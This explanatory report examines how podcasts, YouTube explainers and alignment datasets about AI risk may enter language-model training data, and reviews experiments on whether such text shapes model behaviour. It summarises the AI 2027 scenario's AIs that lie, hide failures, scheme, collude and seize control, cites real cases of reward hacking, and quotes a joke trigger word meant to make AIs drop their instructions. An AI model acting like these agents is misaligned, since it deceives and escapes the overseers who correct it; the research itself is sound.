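Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist when Lex Fridman interviewed him for the third time, in March 2024. The podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* has a chapter called "AI doomers", in which Fridman asks him to explain the doomers' view and why he thinks it is wrong.

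LeCun first answered that superintelligence will not arrive as a single event. He expected developers to start with systems about as smart as a cat or a parrot, and to improve the safeguards as the systems became smarter. Many groups would do this at once, so well-behaved systems could police the ones that went wrong. He also argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that AI systems would lack this wish unless somebody put it in. Social animals such as wolves and chimpanzees evolved it, he said, but orangutans, which are nearly as smart as people, did not.

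Fridman asked about unintended consequences. LeCun conceded that there would be some and that no mathematical proof of safety was coming. He compared making AI safe to designing jet engines, which became extremely reliable through decades of refinement. Fridman then imagined an AI that could persuade anyone of anything, and asked whether governments might use it like a nuclear weapon. LeCun thought people's own AI assistants would screen out such messages like a spam filter. When Fridman pointed out that it had mattered a lot who got nuclear weapons first, LeCun said that AI breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to stay far ahead.

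Fridman's questions were gentler than Patel's. He read out LeCun's joke about people demanding a ban on ballpoint pens, and when LeCun said he was "a little sardonic" online, Fridman urged him never to stop. LeCun thinks the concentration of power in a few companies with closed AI systems is a much bigger danger than anything the pessimists describe.

Fridman's site describes this transcript as "human generated" and warns of errors. One error garbles LeCun's summary of the fear that more intelligent species wipe out others. In the transcript, the more intelligent species are "distinguishing" the others, but LeCun almost certainly said "extinguishing".

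The interview circulates in several forms. Besides Fridman's labelled transcript, an unrelated site hosts an unlabelled one with timestamps, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann Lecun*. On LessWrong, where many users take the opposite view to LeCun's, *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* quotes him at length. The post's author disagrees with some of what he said but found him thoughtful. Copying therefore spreads objections to AI risk as well as warnings about it.

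### Interviews since 2025

Many of the prominent AI-risk interviews of late 2025 followed the publication of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute. Both appeared on Sam Harris's podcast (Sam Harris' *Episode 434*). Yudkowsky also talked to Ezra Klein of The New York Times. The newspaper publishes transcripts of The Ezra Klein Show on its website, but its lawsuit against OpenAI gives developers a particular reason to be careful with them.

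In Modern Wisdom's *#1011* (2025), Yudkowsky told the host, Chris Williamson, that a superhuman AI could kill people as a side effect of its plans, for the resources they use, or because it saw them as a threat. He also denied that greater intelligence makes a system kinder. Foyle used AI to extract quotations from the episode and posted them on LessWrong. The selection preserves some of Yudkowsky's doubt, since it includes him saying "I'd love to be wrong" and explaining that he has arranged his finances so that he could afford to admit it.

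On Patel's show, Andrej Karpathy and the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in late 2025 for more caution about what larger language models can achieve. According to American Affairs, they are not real sceptics, because they still expect AI to become an enormous industry even though they doubt it will transform the world within a few years. In 2026 Fridman interviewed Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and published a full transcript. Fortune (2026) reported that LeCun, who has left Meta, was still rejecting warnings in May 2026, this time of mass unemployment.

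### Speaking and writing for future models

Some guests have considered that models may be trained on what they say. In 2023 Patel asked Yudkowsky whether it would be wise to keep some ideas about alignment off the internet, since developers would presumably train GPT-6 on all of it. Yudkowsky thought it was too late for most of them, and said he wouldn't name any others on a podcast. "It is going to be watching the podcast too, right?" he said. Patel added that the transcript would be available as text. Yudkowsky then joked that AIs must never find out that the word "fisben" obliges them to drop their instructions and obey him.

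Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who recognised early how much models would improve as they grew larger, wants language models to read his work. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, he describes writing as a way to influence future models and to leave them a record of his preferences and judgments. "By writing, you are voting on the future of the shoggoth", he told Patel, as quoted in *Note (2025-11-04 06:39)* (2025). The shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, is a nickname for the strange system behind a chatbot's friendly manner.

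The interview was prepared as text before it was filmed. Branwen talked to Patel for several hours in August 2024 but did not want his voice or face published. They cut padding from the transcript, rearranged some questions and added links. Patel then re-enacted the conversation with a friend and covered the friend with a computer-generated avatar. The video's captions therefore record the re-enactment rather than the original conversation. Branwen also keeps his own copy of the transcript, with later comments added in brackets. He says hardly anyone who watches the podcast also reads the transcripts, but a developer could easily train a model on both the captions and the transcripts.

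Tyler Cowen has gone further. Patel introduces a 2024 interview with him by saying that Cowen now writes for AIs instead of humans. In Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Writing For The AIs* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander grants that writing for AIs could in theory be among the most influential things a writer does, but says that in practice it leaves him "mostly muddled and occasionally creeped out".

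Branwen's advice and Turner's hypothesis conflict for people who warn about AI. Branwen compares writing to a vote, which would mean that staying silent leaves the decision to others. But if models take on the behaviour described in their training text, as Turner hypothesises, a detailed warning may make that behaviour more likely.

### Objections as well as fears

One reply to Turner's worry is that models are also trained on the objections, and the two shows give this some support. A corpus with Yudkowsky's interviews could well contain LeCun's, and Patel's transcripts include his own doubts. A model trained on both sides might learn that people disagree about AI risk, rather than that AI is bound to turn on humans.

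The balance is uneven, however. Fridman's chapter with LeCun lasts 16 minutes and is about 3,200 tokens long, while Patel's interview with Yudkowsky is 48,000. Most of Patel's guests take the prospect of extremely powerful AI seriously, though they disagree about the dangers. *The Scaling Era* includes Yudkowsky but not LeCun or Gary Marcus, another well-known critic of language models. Objections also go out of date. LeCun told Fridman that language models "certainly can't plan", which is no longer true, so a model trained on the transcript could learn something false about itself.

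Even a correct objection may also fail to help, because the hypothesis concerns how AI behaves in the text, not who wins the argument. LeCun begins his rebuttal by describing AI that escapes human control and kills everyone. His claim that progress will be gradual does not describe what an AI would do. His comparison with orangutans and his picture of an assistant that protects its user from manipulation are more useful, because the first describes an intelligent system with no wish to dominate and the second describes a helpful AI. His whole case against the pessimists may give a model only a few such examples of AI behaving well.

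## YouTube explainers on AI risk

Explainer videos use scripts that are written and edited before recording, so their text has little in common with that of a four-hour interview. They are also much shorter. The most popular explainer about AI risk has more than five times the views of Fridman's interview with Yudkowsky, but its transcript is a sixth as long as that of Patel's interview.

### The channels

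Robert Miles, the best-known maker of these videos, talked about AI safety on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computer science, before starting his own channel, Robert Miles AI Safety. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker that has paid for some of his work, wrote in its report *September 2020* (2020) that his videos usually passed 100,000 views by then, up from about 20,000. The report also credits him with coining the term "corrigibility". By September 2025, people had watched his channel for about 773,000 hours, not counting the Computerphile videos. One research collection of alignment texts includes the channel.

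Rational Animations makes animated essays and fables, many of them narrated by Miles. A scriptwriter who posts online as Writer started the channel with an animator in February 2021, using an account that already had some old Minecraft videos. The team had grown to about 40 people by April 2025, according to the analytics site vidIQ (2025). OutlierKit's *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis*, from August 2026, lists 470,000 subscribers and 34.2 million views. The channel's most-viewed video, with 5.5 million views, is about a mathematical simulation called the Game of Life, not AI risk. OutlierKit sorted 48 of the channel's videos by topic and put 16 under AI safety. Recent uploads average just under 12 minutes, so 16 of them would come to about 38,000 tokens, fewer than the 48,000 in Patel's interview with Yudkowsky.

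80,000 Hours launched AI in Context in July 2025 with Aric Floyd as host. The channel is about the risks of transformative AI and what people can do about them (Chana and Floyd, *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*). Its first film, *We're not ready for superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025), was released on 9 July and has passed 10 million views. The second, about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", has passed 3 million. For the third, Floyd interviewed Nate Soares for five hours. The whole conversation would come to about 60,000 tokens, but the film uses only a small part of it.

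Large general channels have covered AI risk too. Kurzgesagt, a science channel with about 24 million subscribers, released *A.I. ‐ Humanity's Final Invention?* (2024), which runs for 16 minutes and 43 seconds and has a transcript of about 3,300 tokens. Crash Course, whose older videos are in the Pile, later made a series on the future of AI. In *What are the possible Futures of AI?*, Crash Course promises an episode on how powerful AI might cause harm. The examples it gives, including surveillance and authoritarianism, are mostly things people would do with AI.

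None of these channels seems to have said publicly how it captions its videos. Makers of scripted videos can paste the script into YouTube, which matches the words to the sound. A reader suggested this to Writer in 2021. Human-made captions, which the YouTube Subtitles dataset required, therefore take far less work for an explainer than for a podcast. But of the three AI-safety channels, only Miles's is old enough to be in that dataset.

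### Scripts as text

Miles told Shapira, in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, that he rarely gives interviews because he is "not nearly as coherent" when he can't write and edit his words first. He also said he can't bring himself to put a false sentence in a video. Viewers of an explainer hear a finished argument, and a model trained on the transcript learns from that same version, with no false starts and little doubt about who is speaking.

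Explainers handle objections differently from podcast interviews. *RA x ControlAI video* (Frost and Miotti, 2025) gives the complete script of a Rational Animations video made with ControlAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk from AI. The script follows a line on a chart from GPT-2 to AI that can design better AI, then to superintelligence, and finally to "incomprehensible machine gods" that wipe out humanity because people are in the way. It raises two doubts, that AI isn't really thinking and that progress will hit a wall, and answers each within a paragraph. The narrator states the sceptics' position for them, whereas LeCun had 16 minutes to put his case to Fridman in his own words. The video ends by asking viewers to join ControlAI.

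The polished script probably passes a quality filter more easily because it reads like an essay, and the FineWeb-Edu filter described earlier doubles the share of essays while reducing the share of transcripts. But some of the script's meaning is lost without the pictures. For example, "this crucial point here" refers to a spot on a chart that a reader of the script can't see.

Rational Animations also publishes its own scripts on the web. A list of posts by the LessWrong user Writer includes 18 from September 2023 to July 2025 about finished videos or their topics. Of these, 15 take at least four minutes to read, which is long enough for a script. A crawler can collect these posts as ordinary web pages, without captions or speech recognition. One of them is titled "How Misaligned AI Personas Lead to Human Extinction – Step by Step".

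Many explainers retell material that was already online. The ControlAI script adapts the long essay *The Compendium*, and other Rational Animations videos adapt stories by Yudkowsky. When the narrator reads a story word for word, the transcript mostly duplicates the original, and a deduplication filter may remove it. The filter keeps a rewritten script as a new document that makes the same argument.

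### The AI 2027 film

The first AI in Context film retells "AI 2027", the AI Futures Project's scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. The film covers the key points in 40 minutes, according to 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025). Coconote's machine-made transcript, *AI 2027 Scenario Overview*, has roughly 6,000 words, or 8,000 tokens.

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI systems, each of which helps build the next. When its safety team finds evidence that one of them, Agent-4, is working against the company, a committee of ten has to decide whether to keep using it. The film shows both outcomes.

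| System | What it does in the story |
|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Speeds up OpenBrain's AI research by 50% |
| Agent-2 | Sincerely tries to do what people ask, but flatters them; might be able to escape and copy itself if it had internet access |
| Agent-3 | Lies to hide failures and uses statistical tricks to make weak results look better |
| Agent-4 | Knows that its goals differ from people's, deceives them, and plans to make its successor serve Agent-4's goals |
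| Agent-5 (if the committee races on) | Talks the committee into giving it more freedom, then conspires with a Chinese AI to stoke an arms race and broker a false peace |
| Consensus-1 (if the committee races on) | Replaces both AIs, takes control of the Earth's resources and lets humanity die out |
| Safer-4 (if the committee slows down) | Is far smarter than people but shares their goals, and helps to negotiate a real treaty |

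Floyd explains that the deception could arise because developers reward behaviour that looks good, which can teach a system to look good without being good. When Agent-3 seems to lie less, the safety team can't tell whether it has become more honest or just better at hiding its lies. Floyd calls this one of the most grounded parts of the story and mentions real systems that hacked a chess game to win or learned to conceal cheating on coding tasks.

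Floyd narrates these things in the present tense and with full knowledge of the machine's motives, whereas an interview guest would normally say that an AI "might" do them. "The reality is agent 3 is not aligned", he says, and Agent-4 treats human safety as "an annoying side constraint". If self-fulfilling misalignment is real, this is close to the kind of text that should cause it, since it describes what an AI wants, how it acts on that and how it avoids being caught. In the video's favour, Agent-4 is always "it", while Yudkowsky's story about being locked in a box put the plotter in the first person.

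The film includes a well-behaved superintelligence, Safer-4, but viewers learn much less about how it behaves than about how Agent-4 and Agent-5 scheme. One expert in the film then says that the ease of alignment in this ending looks like "a fantasy story". Other experts object that AI will take longer to arrive. Neither this objection nor LeCun's claim that progress will be gradual gives a model an example of an AI behaving well.

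Near the end of the video, Floyd says he thinks events are very unlikely to unfold exactly like this scenario. If a developer splits the transcript into short pieces, one from the middle could contain the claim that Chinese agents steal Agent-2 in February 2027 but nothing to show that it is part of a scenario.

Coconote's version also turns OpenBrain into "Open Brand" in places, and the sentence saying that Agent-2 is mostly aligned reads "it is mostly a line". Because there are no speaker labels, the film's critics, who disagree with each other about what is wrong with the scenario, seem to be one person listing complaints.

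### Views and weight in a corpus

At the rate used throughout, a 20-minute video has 3,000 words, or about 4,000 tokens, however many people watch it. By December 2025 people had spent 1.4 million hours watching the AI 2027 film, more than the million hours of YouTube that OpenAI reportedly transcribed. But OpenAI's hours came from many different videos, while the film's viewing hours all repeat the same 8,000 tokens. A model trained on one copy of the transcript processes those tokens once per pass through the data.

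As with the big podcasts, a video's popularity can still matter because it leads to copies. The AI 2027 film has at least two machine-written summaries besides the Coconote transcript, one from Video Highlight and one from BriefRead, both titled *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*. The BBC World Service made its own video about the same scenario. Even the ControlAI script has an automatic summary below it on the Effective Altruism Forum.

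Suppose a corpus contained six different transcripts of the film and 40 summaries of 500 words each. That would be

6 × 8,000 + 40 × 667 ≈ 75,000 tokens,

or about nine times the original. A film with ten million views has 10,000 times the audience of one with a thousand, but even with this much copying it would have only about nine times the text of an equally long film that nobody copied.

Copies of a scripted video should be easier to remove than copies of an interview, since a clear narrator leaves less room for transcribers to differ. Formatting can get in the way. Kurzgesagt's film is also on another video site, Dailymotion (2025), with a timestamp attached to the first word of each line, while the language-learning site VoiceTube has the narration without timestamps. The first 100 words are identical apart from punctuation. But if software treats "00:03But" as a different word from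 "But", only 43 of the 96 five-word sequences in each version match. The overlap is

43 ÷ (96 + 96 − 43) ≈ 29%,

far below the 80% that the Common Pile's filter required. A second upload on Dailymotion breaks the lines in different places, so it could survive as well. A pipeline that strips timestamps first would catch all three.

View counts also matter if a developer uses them to choose videos. If a team picks one YouTube video in 1,000 at random, the AI 2027 film contributes an expected eight tokens. If it takes the most-viewed videos about AI, the film is almost certain to be included and contributes 8,000 tokens. Once the film has enough views to be included, more views add no tokens unless the developer also repeats popular videos.

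None of the three public caption datasets described earlier selected videos by view count. YouTube Subtitles may have leaned towards popular videos because its builders relied on YouTube's search. The effect can't have been strong, though, because Proof News found far more videos of a talking parrot in it than videos by MrBeast. It is unknown whether OpenAI used view counts for its reported collection.

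### What the reach and cost estimates measure

In *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Abramovitch and Chen (2025) estimated what funders of these videos get for their money. They multiplied each channel's views by the length of its videos and the share of each video that people watch, usually assumed to be 33%. They then adjusted this viewing time for how influential the audience is, how well the video conveys its message, and how closely that message matches what a funder wants to say. Finally, they divided by cost to get quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar.

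Good channels got 150 to 300 adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar, while YouTube advertising buys about eight unadjusted minutes per dollar. Rational Animations had spent $4.4 million in total. The AI 2027 film cost $126,000, including staff time. A later estimate put the film at about $160,000, or 11 cents per hour watched, and the MechaHitler film at 39 cents per hour watched.

The rankings are rough. One creator, whose short videos had scored 18, objected that Abramovitch and Chen had underestimated his viewing time by a factor of ten and overstated his costs, and calculated a score of 389. Miles thought his funding had been nearer $300,000 than the $1 million they assumed, and pointed out that they had omitted his Computerphile videos, which account for most of his audience. The quality scores also depend largely on judgement. When Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name AI-safety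 YouTubers, nobody named Dwarkesh Patel and everyone thought of Miles first, which is partly why Miles's audience got a high score.

Newer channels are still looking for money on the same basis. *AI safety YouTube channel*, a 2026 funding page on Manifund, is by a former producer at the science channel Veritasium who reports having about 40,000 subscribers after a few months and wants to reach people who aren't already interested in AI risk.

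All these figures measure human audiences, not value as training data, and the formats that do best with viewers may not be the best sources of training text. Abramovitch and Chen found that videos of 5 to 30 minutes did better than long podcasts, but a three-hour podcast produces about nine times as much text as a 20-minute video and usually costs much less to make. The AI 2027 film cost $126,000 for 8,000 tokens, or nearly $16 a token, a price that makes sense only because millions of people watched it.

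## The Alignment Research Dataset and the size of the recorded debate

Robert Miles's videos are also part of the Alignment Research Dataset, a public collection of writing and talks about AI alignment. People in the field built it, partly so that language models could help them with their research. A separate search index of AI-safety podcasts is more useful for estimating how much recorded talk about AI risk exists, although its reported hours are probably too high.

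### Collecting the talks

In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) set out to map a field whose ideas were scattered across papers, forum posts, blogs and talks. For the talks, a contributor made two YouTube playlists, one of 366 videos that rely heavily on slides and one of 216 that don't. The contributor sorted the audio into batches of about 90 hours because the transcription service Otter.ai limited each user to 100 hours a month.

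Kirchner and colleagues used existing transcripts where available and Otter.ai for the rest, then hired contractors to correct spelling and formatting. This work was unfinished when they released version 1.0 in June 2022. The documentation for that version, *AI Alignment Research Dataset* (2022), includes a request for volunteers to help clean the transcripts, so early copies may contain uncorrected machine transcription. Even cleaned transcripts lack the slides that nearly two-thirds of the videos depended on.

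The paper counts 494 transcripts, of which 457 came from the playlists, 12 are interviews with AI researchers about their views, and 25 came from other sources. The playlists had 582 videos, so about 125 are missing from the dataset, unless the playlists grew later. Transcripts made up 8% of the 6,062 documents about alignment. The whole collection, including papers and posts for comparison, came to 53.6 million words and 89.2 million tokens. That is about 1.7 tokens per word, well above the usual 1.3, probably because technical writing contains many formulas, code and links.

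Kirchner and colleagues used the text to sort alignment research into five areas, but only for papers and Alignment Forum posts. They hoped the full dataset would support tools for researchers, and built early versions of a search engine and a program that summarises articles. Some people in the field wanted to add more speech, and one proposal was to record researchers' calls, because a finished paper shows little of how researchers worked out an idea or what flaws others found in it. On this view, a model that learns from talk about AI risk could become a better research assistant. Turner's hypothesis suggests that the same training might also make the model less trustworthy.

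### The dataset today

Volunteers at StampyAI, the group behind the question-and-answer site AISafety.info, now maintain the dataset. Its card on the sharing site Hugging Face, *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, lists 14,271 documents and 472 megabytes. At the original version's ratio of about 3.9 characters per token, that is roughly 120 million tokens.

The document count is probably out of date. *Reading Safety*, a small training project, reran the collection code to get newer posts. It added three organisations' blogs, removed four sources and dropped every document longer than 8,000 tokens. About 14,500 documents remained, so a full version made today would probably be larger than the one on Hugging Face.

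The dataset takes videos from a playlist called AI Alignment, from other playlists, and from five channels:

- Robert Miles AI Safety
- AI Safety Talks, which has lectures by the researcher Evan Hubinger
- AI Safety Reading Group
- AI Explained, which covers AI news
- AiTech, from the Delft University of Technology

None of the four interview podcasts described earlier is on the list, though single episodes may be in the playlists.

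The file sizes in StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* show how little of the text comes from video:

| Source | Size | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers from arXiv | 117 MB | 27% |
| Alignment Forum | 80 MB | 18% |
| Individually chosen documents | 70 MB | 16% |
| LessWrong (selected posts) | 56 MB | 13% |
| Blogs | 56 MB | 13% |
| Effective Altruism Forum (selected posts) | 29 MB | 7% |
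| YouTube | 21 MB | 5% |
| Everything else | 11 MB | 2% |

At about six bytes per word, the YouTube file has 3.5 million words, or about 4.7 million tokens and 390 hours of speech. The true share of transcripts is somewhat higher than 5%, because Filan posts AXRP interviews on the Alignment Forum, where the dataset would count them as forum posts.

StampyAI offers the whole dataset under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse it, including commercially. The dataset card does not mention any agreement with the people who wrote the texts or gave the talks. A corpus builder who relied on the licence label could include speech that its owners never released for reuse, as can happen with reposted videos in YouTube-Commons.

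The volunteers warn on the card that LessWrong posts have "overweighted content on doom and existential risk", and tell people to beware of this when training models on the dataset. In the warning, they don't mention the talks or explain what might go wrong.

The dataset's main use today seems to be a chatbot. StampyAI's *alignment research dataset* includes instructions for turning the documents into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a passage means, and loading them into an index named after the Stampy chatbot. When somebody asks a question, software can find the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's and give them to a language model with the question. The model can then quote a talk that it never trained on. These passages affect only that conversation and don't change the model itself.

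### Models trained on the dataset

Two small projects are known to have trained models on the dataset. For their summarising program, Kirchner and colleagues took GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model already trained on the Pile, and trained it further on what they had collected. They don't say whether the transcripts were ready by then.

*Reading Safety* trained Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model from Meta, on about 13,500 documents from the updated version. The training took 11 hours on a single processor and changed only a small set of added weights. Afterwards the model seemed slightly more aware of safety concerns and tended to arrange its answers like LessWrong posts, with definitions and assumptions first, but *Reading Safety* found little effect overall. The test reveals almost nothing about recorded talk, because the limit of 8,000 tokens, or 40 minutes of speech, would have removed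 most hour-long lectures and left mainly short explainers.

Tice and colleagues thank the AISafety.info team for making possible their labelled corpus of AI-safety literature, which apparently helped them build a filter. No major developer is known to have trained on the Alignment Research Dataset, but anyone can download it, and most of its text is also on the public web.

### An index of AI-safety podcasts

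One person with no background in software built the podcast search index using AI tools. *PodSearch*, the first announcement, reported 181 episodes, 174 hours and 20,584 "conversation moments", short passages that users can search for and jump to. By 2026 the builder was reporting 392 episodes, 1,259 hours and 75,534 moments. These episodes came from the Dwarkesh Podcast, the Lex Fridman Podcast, the 80,000 Hours Podcast, AXRP, The Inside View, AI Safety Talks, the Future of Life Institute's podcast and Robert Miles AI Safety.

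These figures don't fit together well. The builder had added 211 episodes and 1,085 hours, which means that the new episodes would average

1,085 ÷ 211 ≈ 5.1 hours.

The first 181 episodes averaged 58 minutes. A few of Fridman's interviews last more than five hours, episodes of the 80,000 Hours Podcast usually last two to four hours, and most of Miles's videos are far shorter.

The number of moments suggests an explanation. Dividing 1,259 hours by 75,534 moments gives 60.0 seconds, so the builder may have calculated the total by counting each moment as a minute. But the moments seem to overlap. In announcing the larger index, the builder gave the starting times of ten moments, such as 35:20 and 1:14:40, and all ten are exact multiples of 40 seconds. If a new one-minute moment starts every 40 seconds, the total counts half of the audio twice. The real length would be

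75,534 × 40 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 839 hours,

or 2.1 hours per episode, which is much more believable. The added episodes would then average 3.2 hours, which is still long but possible if many are from Fridman and 80,000 Hours. The builder has not confirmed this. The earlier index had a moment every 30 seconds, so it must have divided the audio differently.

### What the index leaves out

The builder checked the index for gaps before writing about the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano. The index had eight appearances by Christiano but only three by Yudkowsky: his interviews with Fridman and Patel, and a 2016 lecture. It lacked his well-known interview on the cryptocurrency show Bankless, an interview on EconTalk, and his late-2025 conversations with Sam Harris, Ezra Klein and Chris Williamson. It also had nothing from Doom Debates, Rationally Speaking or The Cognitive Revolution, three shows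 that often cover AI risk.

The eight shows also don't include smaller podcasts such as Into AI Safety, which has 35 episodes, and Consistently Candid, which has 19. AISafety.info recommends several podcast series from AI Safety Fundamentals, which runs courses on the subject, but these are missing too, as are the Rational Animations and AI in Context videos.

The index can't include every episode of the shows it covers, because the 80,000 Hours Podcast and AXRP alone have 396 episodes between them, four more than the whole index. Leaving out episodes about climate change or nuclear war makes sense for a collection about AI, but the builder has not published a rule for choosing episodes. The index also includes material only loosely about risk, since Fridman's guests often spend most of an interview on how AI works or on their own careers.

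### Why search results are not counts

The builder concluded from searches that deceptive alignment "dominates the conversation". In deceptive alignment, an AI behaves well during training only so that it can pursue other goals later. A search for the topic returned eight relevant moments from four podcasts.

Eight one-minute moments are 0.01% of the index, too small a share to dominate it. The number of results also doesn't measure how much guests discussed deceptive alignment. The search engine returns the moments closest in meaning to the query, and a cutoff that the builder can set anywhere determines how many appear. If guests talked about deceptive alignment twice as much, the search might still return eight results, and a query about gardening could return some too.

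Searching by meaning can also return the same passage for related subjects. If Hubinger explains how a model might work out what its trainers want and play along, that minute may appear in a search for "deceptive alignment", even if he doesn't use the phrase, and in a search for "mesa-optimization", the older term for training that produces a system with goals of its own. Adding the two sets of results together would count that minute twice. When moments overlap, a single remark can also appear in two of them.

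To measure how often people discuss a subject, someone has to check whether each moment, or each one in a random sample, is about that subject. If 30 of 1,000 randomly chosen moments were about deceptive alignment, that subject would make up about 3% of the index, give or take one percentage point. The same sample would show how much of the index is about AI risk at all.

### From hours to a share of a corpus

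At 9,000 words and 12,000 tokens an hour, the reported total gives

1,259 × 9,000 ≈ 11.3 million words, or 15.1 million tokens.

That is 0.003% of a 500-billion-token corpus, about the size Tice and colleagues used, and 0.0001% of a 15-trillion-token corpus, about two and a half times the size of Olmo 3's pretraining data. With the corrected 839 hours, the total falls to 10.1 million tokens and both shares fall by a third.

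The index misses many shows, and a corpus can contain several copies of one conversation, but quality filters remove some transcripts. The table combines these effects.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours in the index | 839 | 839 | 1,259 |
| Multiplier for missing shows | 1.5 | 3 | 10 |
| Copies of each conversation | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Share that passes the filters | 40% | 60% | 100% |
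| Tokens in the corpus | 6 million | 36 million | 755 million |
| Share of 500 billion tokens | 0.001% | 0.007% | 0.15% |
| Share of 15 trillion tokens | 0.00004% | 0.0002% | 0.005% |

The low multiplier of 1.5 is the easiest to defend. The YouTube part of the Alignment Research Dataset adds about 390 hours, though some of it is also in the index. The 54 episodes of Into AI Safety and Consistently Candid would add about 80 more, assuming an hour and a half each. The multiplier of 10 is a guess that allows for news podcasts, conference recordings and the many YouTube channels nobody has listed. The copy numbers are based on cases like AXRP, whose interviews are on several websites. The two lower filter rates are close to the estimates for the Jan Leike interview.

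The shares for the smaller corpus are probably too high in all three columns, because 500 billion tokens are too few to cover the whole web. If a developer drew those tokens at random from a collection of 15 trillion, only one transcript in 30 would be included, and the share would be the same as in the full collection. The last row is therefore the better guide for most models, unless a developer deliberately selects text about AI. Only experiments can show whether such a small share matters.

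There is far more written text about AI risk than recorded talk. The written part of the Alignment Research Dataset comes to about 115 million tokens, more than ten times the corrected total for the podcast index, even though it includes only selected posts from LessWrong. Removing every podcast from a corpus would leave most of the discussion of AI risk in place.

### Counting the true share

Nobody seems to have counted AI-risk talk in an open training corpus, but it could be done. The quantity to measure is

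share = tokens of AI-risk talk, counted each time they repeat ÷ all tokens in the training run.

YouTube-Commons would be the easiest place to start counting. Princeton University lists a word count for each transcript, along with its channel, its original language and the language of any translation. Anyone with a list of AI-risk channels could add up the words in an afternoon, with and without the translations.

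Most web corpora don't identify shows, so a researcher would have to search for the words spoken in them. The researcher could take 20 unusual eight-word sequences from across each known episode and look for them in the corpus. If another transcription of the same audio gets one word in 20 wrong at random, each sequence still has a 0.95⁸, or 66%, chance of matching, so the search would almost certainly find any complete copy. A document with only one match is probably an article quoting the episode, while several matches close together suggest an excerpt.

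This would miss shows that aren't on the researcher's list. Finding those requires a classifier that recognises talk about AI risk, but the subject is so rare that most of what even a good classifier flagged would be irrelevant. If AI-risk talk is 0.0001% of a corpus and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, it will flag about 1,000 irrelevant tokens for every relevant one. Searching only the transcripts, which make up 2.5% of the cleaned crawl that Wettig and colleagues labelled, would reduce that ratio to about 25 to one. People could then check a sample of the flagged text.

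Kirchner and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise alignment papers, but it would not be accurate enough for this. Given one alignment paper and one other AI paper that alignment researchers had cited, it scored the alignment paper higher about 75% of the time. It also relies on titles and abstracts, or on the opening paragraphs of a forum post, whereas podcasts often open with a greeting and an advertisement.

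The last step is to decide how much of each transcript counts. Dollman (2025), in *AISF Final Project*, collected the complete back catalogues of four podcasts to measure how much of their content is about AI. For Hard Fork, a New York Times technology show, he divided the transcripts into sections and classified each one. For The Ezra Klein Show, he classified whole episodes using large random samples of their text, and he was surprised by how few were about AI, given how seriously Klein takes the subject. He planned to label discussion of AI safety separately from other discussion of AI, which an estimate of AI-risk text would need. Labelling by section matters most for shows like Fridman's, where AI risk may take up only one short chapter of a long interview.

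## Experiments on whether AI-risk text changes model behaviour

Podcasts may make up only a few millionths of a training corpus, but they could still matter if text about AI strongly affects how models behave. Tice and colleagues measured this effect by training language models from scratch and varying the content of the training text about AI.

### Four models and their training text

The four main models each have 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and another 50 billion tokens in midtraining. The midtraining data included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to train the models on the format of the tests. Training one model from start to finish cost about $35,000.

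The unfiltered model got ordinary web text, including everything in it about AI. For the filtered model, the team removed most of the text about AI. The other two models got the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, written by other language models, about AI systems facing a difficult choice. The AI chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. In both cases, the synthetic documents made up about 1% of the data, or 5.5 billion tokens.

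The filter used a long list of words and phrases. It removed any document that contained a term such as "OpenAI", "Skynet" or "large language models", or that mentioned something like an AI or a robot together with a word such as "kills" or "dangerous". The team wanted the list to catch all of 230 hand-labelled documents about AI or other non-human minds in conflict with people, and accepted many false alarms to achieve this. The list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. Technical terms such as "neural networks" were among the most common triggers. The team replaced the removed documents by repeating others, so the filtered model trained on just as many tokens.

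### A podcast in the midtraining data

No published evidence confirms that any of the four interview podcasts is in a particular model's training data. But Tice and colleagues print an excerpt from another show that their filter caught in the midtraining data. The show is Jordan Harbinger's general-interest interview podcast.

The printed text starts 26 minutes and 44 seconds into the episode, with Harbinger advertising a free networking course. He then returns to his guest, Byron Reese. The next remark is that if the world had a second human-like species as intelligent as people, "there's no way we wouldn't be at genocidal conflict with one another". The document ends with a quiz question about the course's name, followed by the answer.

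The caption describes the remark as a reference to conflict between humans and AIs, but the printed passage is about an imaginary species and doesn't mention AI. The rest of the episode may make the connection. The speaker is also unclear, because the only speaker label in the passage is Harbinger's and the remark comes just after he hands back to Reese. A model trained on this document gets a grim prediction about rival minds without the surrounding argument, along with a test about the advertisement.

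The quiz suggests that a dataset builder turned web pages into reading exercises and incidentally included the podcast. A transcript can thus end up in midtraining without anyone choosing it for its content about AI. The team did not count how many other podcasts were in the data.

### How podcasts became test questions

Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the 2,671 test questions from 136 texts on AI safety. The texts were 53 posts from an Anthropic blog, 33 from the blog of the safety group Redwood Research, 25 essays by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, 14 transcripts from the 80,000 Hours Podcast, 10 from the Dwarkesh Podcast, and the "AI 2027" scenario. Podcast transcripts made up 24 of the 136 texts, or 18%. The team did not publish a breakdown of the questions by source, but about 470 would come from podcasts if every text had produced the same number.

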